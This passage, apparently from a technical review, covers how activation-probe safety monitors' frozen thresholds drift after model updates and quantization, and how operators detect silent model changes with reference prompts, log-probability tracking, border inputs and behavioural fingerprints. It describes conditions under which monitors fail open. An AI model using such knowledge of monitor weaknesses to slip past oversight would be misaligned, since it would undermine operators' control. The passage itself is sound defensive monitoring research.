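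The instruct models in Phase 1 received text without the template they had learned in training, which would not happen in a real deployment. In Phase 2, three updates changed the text around the prompt as well as the weights, and both cells that failed closed came from these three. Of the six updates that left that text unchanged, none failed closed and one failed open.

The results also changed when Shire and Kim had the probe read the last token of the templated prompt instead of averaging over the message. The Llama and Qwen updates failed open, and the OLMo-2 update no longer failed. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and the probe's training settings for this test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position. Still, an operator can't assume that an update will push every monitor in the same direction.

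*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Shire and Kim describe, provides more direct evidence on how the kind of update matters. It tested probes across the base and post-training versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. By their account, the rankings held up while the thresholds drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved the thresholds less than updates to the base model. This supports the idea that the first step away from a base model shifts thresholds the most. But Shire and Kim give none of the study's error rates, so their account gives little indication of how large the difference is.

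### How far shift and spread explain the failures

If updates mainly shift and stretch the scores, two numbers should be enough to account for the new false-positive rate. Shire and Kim test this with a "two-moment" model, named after the mean and the standard deviation. They take the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, and move each old score $s$ to

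$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

This is the same change as $as + c$ above, with $a = \sigma_1/\sigma_0$ and $c = \mu_1 - a\mu_0$. They then count how many moved scores reach the threshold and compare the resulting false-positive ratio with the real one. The change keeps the shape of the old distribution, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

For Phase 2, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before they had any test scores. Across seven layers for each of the nine updates, the model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ratio in 57 of 63 cells (90%). This figure overstates the model's success, because the rate had barely moved in 41 of the 63 cells and there was little to explain. In the 22 cells where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model succeeded in 17, while a version with a shift but no stretch succeeded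 in nine. Phase 1 has more cells that moved, and the gap there is wider. The model succeeded in 103 of 120 with both the shift and the stretch, and in 32 with the shift alone.

The spread of the scores therefore matters as well as the average, as it did in the worked example. The model's errors presumably come from changes in the shape of the distribution, especially in its upper tail, that the average and spread can't describe. The model can explain a new release's false-positive rate but can't forecast it, because it needs that release's scores on the same prompts used to measure the rate.

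The average activation can move a long way without moving the average score much. If $d$ is the change in the average harmless activation, in the probe's rescaled units, the average score changes by

$$w^{\top}d = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the probe's weights. To see how training data affects this, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table gives the results after 25 training steps. The first two rows are for one layer, and the last is for the worst layer in each model.

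| | Alpaca | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the change, $\lVert d\rVert$ | 28.9 | 51.2 |
| $\cos\theta$ | −0.0013 | +0.0408 |
| Highest false-positive rate, relative to the 1% target | 1.6 times | 21.3 times |

Both changes are almost at right angles to the probe's weights. But multiplying the first two rows together shows that the safety data moved the average score roughly 50 times as far as the general data did, although it moved the activations less than twice as far. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they don't claim to have proven that this is the cause. Each result comes from one training run. The errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400.

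Retraining the probe on the updated model hardly improved its ranking in these experiments. The median gain in AUROC was 0.002, so the probe's direction still worked and only the threshold was out of date. But Duan found that fine-tuning often damaged the ranking itself. The median loss in AUROC was 0.037 for Duan's fine-tuned models and about 0.009 for Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim can't say whether the models, the data or the amount of training explains the difference.

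### A 5% target

Raising the target from 1% to 5% reduced the number of cells that failed closed from ten to five, out of 18. The same Mistral update failed open at both targets. The five cells that stopped failing were all close to the cut-off, with ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%.

A looser target isn't safer just because its ratios are lower. In the worst case, the ratio fell from 17.4 to 5.2, but 5.2 times the 5% target still puts about a quarter of harmless prompts above the threshold. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more than it did on the old model, where only the choice of prompts could cause a miss. By this test, two of seven updates on Aegis caused damage at the 1% target and six of seven did at 5%. A 5% threshold is less noisy because more prompts lie above it, so a given error is easier to detect, but Shire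 and Kim couldn't fully explain why the two measures disagree. An operator therefore has to check the threshold at the target rate in use.

### Scores that don't come from activation probes

The argument about order and values applies to any score with a cut-off. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and decides at each pause whether to offer a hint. A small model called a gate estimates the probability that a hint is needed. They trained six gates for the same task. For each one, they found the threshold that would cause false alarms at 2% of the pauses that needed no hint. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pauses that needed a hint) and recall (the share of needed hints that the gate caught).

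| Gate | F1 at its own best threshold | Threshold for 2% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.811 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.760 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.721 | 0.205 |

SmolLM2-360M and Gemma-3-1B perform almost equally well at their own best thresholds, but one model's best threshold is about twice the other's. In the worst case, using another gate's threshold lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1 by 28 points. RoBERTa-large separated the cases best, yet its probabilities were the furthest from the real frequencies, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities.

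These gates are different models, not releases of one model, and they also differ in how well they rank cases. Talukder and Haque's results show what can happen when an operator swaps one model for another behind a fixed threshold. An ordinary update would probably shift the appropriate threshold less.

None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells involves quantization, and Duan's tests of quantized models didn't measure the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. The nearest result for probes involves pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights. In another anonymous submission, which Shire and Kim cite, a probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold fell after pruning.

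Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this for a model's own confidence at 4 bits. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, they tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks, SQuAD2, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. The model assigns probabilities to "answerable" and "unanswerable", and the label with the higher probability becomes its prediction, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5.

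After GPTQ quantization with Wikipedia sample text, the models matched their full-precision originals' decisions on only 74% of questions, and the share of questions they classified as answerable changed by an average of 23 percentage points. When three-quarters of the sample text came from questions near the original model's decision boundary, agreement rose to 85% and the average change fell to 10 points. One very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, distorts these averages. Without it, agreement with this second sample text was 94% and the change was about 1 point.

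Stretching alone can't explain these changes, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, and multiplying log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. The scores must have shifted or changed order. Stretching can move scores across other thresholds, however. Suppose a system sends answers with confidence below 80% to a person for checking. If an update doubled the log-odds, an answer with 70% confidence would rise to 84% and go straight to the user.

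Yang and colleagues found that confidence also shifted on other tasks. Across nine datasets, GPTQ calibrated on Wikipedia text changed the gap between the two most likely options by an average of 19 percentage points. But accuracy also fell in 76% of the combinations of model and dataset, and quantization narrowed the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. So at least some of the damage is to the ranking, which a new threshold can't repair. The study did not report AUROC alongside error rates at a frozen threshold, so its results support the claim that confidence thresholds can go out of date after quantization, but don't show this happening while the ranking stays intact.

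If an update made every reasoning trace longer by the same proportion, the traces would keep their order by length, but more of them would cross a fixed limit. This is only an inference. Lian, Lotfi, Helcig, Alimaskina and their colleagues measured how quantization changes trace length, but none of them set a length threshold on one release and measured its error rates on the next.

If 5% of the 16-bit Qwen3-8B's traces on GSM8K exceed a length limit, about 12% would exceed it if every trace became 43% longer. This rough estimate uses trace lengths from Helcig and colleagues and assumes that their logarithms are normally distributed. Lian and colleagues found a 43% increase for plain 4-bit rounding in other Qwen3 models. Real updates don't lengthen every trace equally, and careful 4-bit methods usually lengthen them much less.

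## How can fixed reference prompts show that a model has changed?

An operator can detect a changed model by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the new outputs with stored ones. Because the prompts stay fixed, a difference can't come from a change in what users send. But two runs of the same release often produce different outputs by chance, so the operator has to measure that variation first.

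### Building and running a reference set

The prompts should cover the system's core workflows and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite of such prompts, which the operator reruns whenever the model version, the prompt template, the method for ranking retrieved documents or the document collection changes.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answers. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, using several phrasings with the same intended meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the result by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings. The researchers recommend at least three paraphrases of each question. An operator should then keep every paraphrase unchanged, because the effect of an edit could be mistaken for a change in the model.

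The number of repeats depends on what the operator wants to learn. Suppose an update changes the pass rate by different amounts on different prompts, with variance $\tau^2$ between prompts, and the result of a single run has variance $\sigma^2$. If the operator runs $P$ prompts $S$ times each on both releases, the average change has a variance of about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{PS}.$$

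More repeats shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both, so for a fixed number of requests, using many prompts with few repeats gives the best estimate of the average change. Repeats are still needed to find which prompts changed and to catch faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, a routing error affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that 16% rate, three requests would have had a 41% chance of including an affected one, and twenty a 97% chance.

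An operator should store more than the answers, because a later question may need evidence that the answers don't contain.

| Output to store | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Rendered input, with the template applied | Finding edits to the template or default system text |
| Final answer | Scoring correctness and format, and rescoring if the judge changes |
| Reasoning trace | Comparing length, loops and unfinished reasoning |
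| Token probabilities | Finding shifts too small to change the text |
| Activations, if available | Rescoring prompts with an activation probe |

Camuffo and colleagues also advise recording the provider, model name, version, date, precision, batch size and hardware. If the model can reason before answering, the set should include runs with reasoning on and off, since fine-tuning can change one mode more than the other.

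To measure normal variation, the operator compares the old release with itself. Kaplan did this with two samples from the same model and found no difference, as expected. But when Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o an identical request 100 times, the probability it assigned to one of two options ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range remained this wide at a temperature of 0. Single readings before and after an update could therefore differ by 24 percentage points even if the model's behavior had not changed. Repeating the old-against-old comparison many times, at different hours and server loads, shows how large the differences can be without an update. An alarm set at the 99th percentile of these differences should go off on about 1% of checks when nothing has changed.

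### How much numerical noise to expect

Batch size and precision cause some of this variation, and Khatri also measured how far they move the activations. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the two 8-billion-parameter models' activations at the last prompt token by about 1% of their length. In float16, the movement was about an eighth as large, which matches that format's three extra bits of precision ($2^3 = 8$). For Gemma-3-4B, the only model Khatri could test on the same processor throughout, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the model from 32 bits to bfloat16 did.

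Each batch size introduced its own noise into the activations, which differed about as much between batch sizes of 4 and 16 as between 4 and 8. An alarm that required exact matches would therefore go off whenever the server's load changed the batch size, and a baseline measured at only one batch size would understate the noise.

Most of these movements don't change whether a probe's answer is marked right or wrong. Average accuracy misses many of those that do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If $b$ of $n$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, but the share of answers whose marking changed is $(b+c)/n$. Khatri calculated both for the same examples.

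| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Average change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.31 |

At the twentieth token, accuracy understated the changes by a factor of nine. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the probes hadn't become worse. The affected examples were close to the threshold. Most of the changes came from differences in the generated text. An operator can avoid these changes by running the old release's saved replies through the new release, so that the probe reads the same tokens both times.

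Khatri's two tasks, spam and sentiment, are fairly easy. A safety monitor that handles harder cases at a 1% false-positive rate would probably have more scores near its threshold. Precision can also cause outright failure. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number float16 can represent, and 80% of the stored arrays contained invalid values. Even a very small reference set would reveal this failure.

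### Log-probability tracking

Some providers' APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses these values to detect model changes and needs only the prompt "x".

1. Send "x" to the model $N$ times, asking for one token each time, and store the log probabilities. The main experiments used $N = 10$.
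2. Do the same at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability before and after, and call the averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. Over all $n$ tokens seen, the test statistic is the average absolute difference,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

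5. Mix the $2N$ responses together, split them at random into two groups of $N$ and recalculate $S$. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.40 and −1.50 before, and −0.46 and −1.38 after. Then $S$ is 0.09. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.09, the p-value is 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. One arbitrary prompt can be enough to detect a change because most updates alter weights throughout the network, which slightly changes the probabilities even for unrelated text.

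Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise, in varying amounts. AUROC here is the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one.

| Method | Requests | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
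| Log-probability tracking | "x", with one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap substantially, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. Log-probability tracking could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, probably because one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. The benchmark contains no quantized models. Log-probability tracking did detect random noise, which resembles the rounding in quantization, but this is only indirect evidence that it would detect quantization.

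AUROC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, so this detector has the same problem as the monitors it might protect. For live tracking, Chauvin and colleagues compared successive windows of 24 hourly responses. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Among 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) followed for more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of these changes; two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Comparing neighbouring windows could also miss a gradual change, which a fixed baseline would catch.

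Access is the main obstacle. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints returned log probabilities.

### Border inputs

If a provider returns only text, an operator can look for prompts where two next tokens are almost tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. Let $g$ be the gap between the two leading tokens' raw scores. At temperature $T$, ignoring all other tokens, the leader's probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g/T})$. A small change $\delta$ in the gap moves $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta/T$, and the random error of one sample is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise,

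$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T}\,|\delta|.$$

At a tie, $p$ is one half and the ratio is $|\delta|/(2T)$, which grows without limit as the temperature $T$ approaches zero. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T$, and the signal disappears. The table shows the leading token's probability before and after an update that widens the gap by 0.1.

| Temperature | Tied tokens | Leader ahead by 2 |
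| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% → 52.5% | 88.1% → 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → almost 100% | 100% → 100% |

Exact ties should almost never happen, but the limited precision of the scores and the noise in serving make them common enough to use. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep the prompts that return different tokens. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later three times each for every check. For each prompt, they calculate the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies,

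$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|,$$

which is one minus the overlap that Helcig and colleagues used for quantized models. The average over the five prompts is the test statistic.

Three samples per prompt are enough only if the check uses several prompts. When a prompt has an unchanged 50–50 tie between two tokens, all three samples agree a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a model that has settled on one token. If five such prompts are independent, all three samples agree on every one of them only about once in 1,000 checks.

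On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Like the tests of log-probability tracking, these tests covered fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise but not quantization.

Border inputs were found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Two gpt-oss endpoints were unusable because the provider hid the reasoning trace, which included the first token. A border input for one model is no more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so an operator may have to search for new ones after every update.

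In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of the eight, the provider's changelog shows that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. This confirms that the detected change was real, but almost any test would have caught such a large change.

### Behavioural fingerprints and e-values

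The same set of ordinary prompts can serve every model if the operator is willing to send more requests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that sends 800 short requests, several per prompt. It converts each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the full collection is the fingerprint. For each prompt, the system then calculates the energy distance,

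$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two replies from the old fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new one. The last two terms subtract the normal variation within each fingerprint. If a reply could only pass or fail, with pass rates of $p$ before and $q$ after, the formula would reduce to $2(p-q)^2$. The system adds up the distances over all prompts and gets a p-value by mixing and splitting the replies, as in log-probability tracking.

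Repeating such a test makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty-four independent hourly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days. Li notes that a standard test repeated at every step has no valid error guarantee if the operator uses the results to decide when to stop. Leshin and colleagues therefore combine the evidence using e-values.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a bet that the model has changed. The operator starts with one unit of money, stakes all of it at every check and multiplies it by each new e-value. If the model has not changed, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts.

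A standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which averages 1 if $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Check | p-value | e-value | Money after the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 10 | 78 |

The fourth check sets off the alarm. The guarantee requires each e-value to average at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. Comparing every new fingerprint with the same baseline can break this condition, because an unusual baseline makes every later comparison look suspicious. Leshin and colleagues don't give their combination rule or alarm threshold, so it is hard to judge how much this matters for their system. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends each new prompt to both the old and the new model, which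 avoids a shared baseline but requires keeping the old model available.

Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor by changing a model that they hosted themselves. One fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a different model family, a version upgrade, new serving software or a move from bfloat16 to 8-bit numbers. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. They report stable readings before and after each change but no false-alarm rate.

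Choosing among the three methods depends mainly on what the provider exposes.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | 10 | 10 baseline requests |
| Border inputs | Text of the first token, at a very low temperature | 15 | A search, then 250 baseline requests |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Text of short replies | 800 | One baseline fingerprint |

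None of the three methods identifies what changed or whether it matters to users.

### Counting changed outcomes before a release

To find out whether a change matters, an operator can run the old and new releases on the tasks they have to do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure, the probability that a request gets a different outcome from two consecutive versions,

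$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering it, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. The measure doesn't detect when a correct answer becomes wrong, because both count as answering. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair it with correctness scores. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

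When the outcome is correctness, the direction of each change matters. A negative flip is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides the number of negative flips by the number of questions the old model got right. Suppose a release answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update breaks 60 of those and fixes 80 others. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the outcome-change rate is 14% and the negative flip rate is 7.5%. *AgentDevel* (2026), a system for improving AI agents automatically, decides whether to release a candidate based on flips in both directions, and discards any candidate that fails.

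Random sampling produces flips as well. A prompt that passes 90% of the time will change outcome between 18% of pairs of runs, even if the model stays the same. The operator can correct for this by also measuring how often each release disagrees with itself. If a prompt's pass rates are $p$ before and $q$ after, then

$$D_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}}\right) = (p-q)^2.$$

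For pass-or-fail replies to a single prompt, the corrected rate is $(p-q)^2$, which is half the energy distance. For a reference set, it is the average of $(p-q)^2$ over the prompts, so improvements on some prompts can't cancel out regressions on others.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried a small regression test on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication code, data validation and structured output, ran each three to five times through Claude's web interface, and checked the results partly by hand. The authentication and database code was mostly stable, but responses to JSON tasks changed more. On some of these tasks, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either could break software that depends on the reply, even if the solution is sound.

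Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, which they take as a possible sign of a silent infrastructure change. Chance is at least as plausible, since a model that passes 90% of the time has a 24% probability of passing five runs in a row and then failing at least one of the next five. The study shows that separate categories can reveal problems that an overall score would hide, but it gives no pass rates and sometimes compares models of different sizes.

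The proposed remedy is a compatibility gate, which holds back an update if any category falls below a limit the operator has set. One example limit is a pass rate above 95%. Five passes out of five can't establish that rate, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 independent trials with no failures.

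### Weaknesses of a fixed set

A reference set becomes less useful as it ages. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026), a method for testing models on current news, warns that public prompts can enter model development, and the test then partly measures the model's familiarity with them. Keeping the prompts private helps, although a hosted model's provider still receives them. The provider could recognise a constant query such as "x" and return a consistent answer. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The operator has to run the fresh prompts on the old release before it is withdrawn, to have a baseline for the new results.

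A fixed set can also miss the requests that an update breaks. If a fault affects 1% of requests, 100 randomly chosen prompts have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance. More prompts don't help if none of them can trigger the fault. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier thinking appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so single-turn prompts would never have exposed it. Chishti and colleagues note that there is no accepted way to measure how well a set of prompts covers a deployed system's behaviour.

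Sensitive detectors have the opposite weakness, because they also respond to changes that don't matter. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint in December 2025, the provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Another provider's endpoint triggered an alarm at almost every fingerprint in November. Log-probability tracking found a change that altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

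Raising the alarm threshold would reduce such alarms, but it could also hide a small change that matters. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* lets the operator set a tolerance for a behaviour, such as how toxic the replies are, so that only larger shifts count. Chauvin and colleagues suggest log-probability tracking as a first check that takes little compute and triggers a fuller investigation. The operator could run this check hourly and, when it detects a change, rerun the regression suite and rescore the stored prompts with every monitor that depends on the model.

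## How can stored prompts show that an old threshold no longer applies?

Measures of how much a model has changed overall are a poor guide to whether its monitors still work at their old thresholds. Shire and Kim found that activations changed very little from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, with a linear centred kernel alignment of at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the frozen probe flagged about three times as many harmless prompts. Moving Mistral-7B to another processor changed its activations but barely affected the false-positive rate.

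Statisticians make the same distinction for models whose inputs change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should react only to shifts that substantially worsen performance. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a shift is harmful if the error rises too far above its level under normal conditions. This definition also works for model updates. An operator with a 1% threshold might decide in advance that a false-positive rate of 2% is unacceptable, and then test whether the new release reaches it.

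### Counting prompts above the threshold

The most direct check reuses the harmless prompts that set the threshold. The operator runs them through the new release, applies the old probe and counts the scores that reach the old threshold $T$. With $n$ prompts and new scores $s_1(x_i)$, the estimated false-positive rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s_1(x_i) \ge T\right].$$

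If 10 of 1,000 stored prompts reached the threshold on the old release and 24 do on the new one, the estimated rate has risen from 1% to 2.4%. This check requires no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores, and must have access to the new model's activations.

Live traffic seems like an easier source, but it mixes two causes. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, a monitor flags

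$$(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

of all requests, where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. With 1% harmful requests, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 70%, the monitor flags 1.69% of traffic. That figure rises to 2.38% if harmful requests double to 2%, and also if an update raises the FPR to 1.7%. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that goes off when the share of production data above a threshold rises significantly. Applied to a monitor's flags, it could catch this jump but couldn't separate the two causes.

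### How many prompts the check needs

At a 1% threshold, the result depends on only a handful of prompts. The table gives the range that contains the count about 95% of the time, calculated from the binomial distribution. The last column gives the chance that the count falls above the 1% range when the true rate is 2%.

| Harmless prompts | Count if the rate is 1% | Count if the rate is 2% | Chance of detecting the rise |
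| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0–5 | 1–8 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4–17 | 12–29 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 37–64 | 81–120 | Over 99.9% |

With 200 prompts, the operator would usually miss a doubling of false alarms. A normal count also offers little reassurance, because two flags out of 200 are compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6% at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 1.8% for 10 flags out of 1,000 and 1.3% for 50 out of 5,000.

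Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for planning the size of the set. The 95% range around a measured rate $p$ is roughly $\pm 2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting this equal to a chosen fraction $r$ of the rate and solving for $n$ gives, for small $p$,

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

It takes about 1,600 prompts to measure a 1% rate to within half its value, 6,400 to measure it to within a quarter, and 40,000 to measure it to within a tenth. A 0.1% rate needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Very low rates stay uncertain even with a lot of data. Berlin set a fraud detector's threshold for a 0.01% rate and tested it on 139,315 legitimate card transactions. Only 13 reached the threshold, so the 95% interval for the rate ran from 0.005% to 0.016%.

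These ranges assume a fresh sample of prompts. Running the same prompts on both releases gives a more precise estimate of the change, because only prompts that cross the threshold contribute to it. Suppose 11 of 1,000 prompts newly reach the threshold and one drops below it, so the number reaching it rises from 10 to 20. The standard error of this one-point rise is about $\sqrt{11+1}/1{,}000$, or 0.35 percentage points. With a separate set of prompts for each release, it would be about 0.54 points.

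The paired comparison can't show whether the threshold was originally right. Shire and Kim give a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points for the true false-positive rate of a threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts. A threshold that flags exactly 1% of its own calibration prompts may therefore flag 0.7% or 1.3% of other harmless prompts, even before any update. To learn the new release's actual rate, the operator should also count flags on harmless prompts that were not used to set the threshold.

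### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

Counting ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses all the scores of the stored harmless prompts by assuming that they follow a bell curve. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores on the old release, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same on the new one. The check compares the two bell curves' tails above the threshold,

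$$G = \frac{\bar{\Phi}\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{\bar{\Phi}\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)},$$

where $\bar{\Phi}(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Shire and Kim average this ratio over five probes. The alarm goes off if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5, which means the false-positive rate appears to have doubled or halved.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the old scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The threshold is then 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated old rate is 0.82%.

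| New mean | New standard deviation | Estimated new rate | $G$ | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.8 | 1.25 | 1.25% | 1.5 | No |
| −3.0 | 1.40 | 1.61% | 1.96 | No |
| −2.8 | 1.40 | 2.28% | 2.8 | Yes |

Neither the shift nor the extra spread would trigger the alarm on its own, but together they nearly triple the estimated rate. An operator who tracked only the average score would see the same small change in the first and third rows.

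If the scores follow a bell curve, the estimate is less noisy than a count. For a 1% rate and 1,000 prompts, its random error is about 16% of the rate, compared with 31% for counting. Halving the counting error would take about four times as many prompts. Shire and Kim predicted that, with only 200 prompts, the estimate would separate damaged from undamaged monitors better than a count, and their results matched the prediction.

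Real scores, however, are not perfectly bell-shaped. To test how much this matters, Shire and Kim added constants to the scores from new releases. The estimated-rate check flagged 95% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, but also 43% of those in which it hadn't. At least 80% of these false alarms came from downward shifts. In eight of nine cases, the scores had more extreme high values than a bell curve would, so a downward shift should lower the true rate less than the formula predicts. This doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because the cases with the heaviest tails did not have the largest errors.

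### How the checks compare

Shire and Kim compared five checks on 156 cells from the first phase of their experiments, where a cell is one update tested at one layer on one dataset. They classed a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half. They divided the harmless prompts in 1,000 ways, and on average about 103 cells were damaged.

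| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
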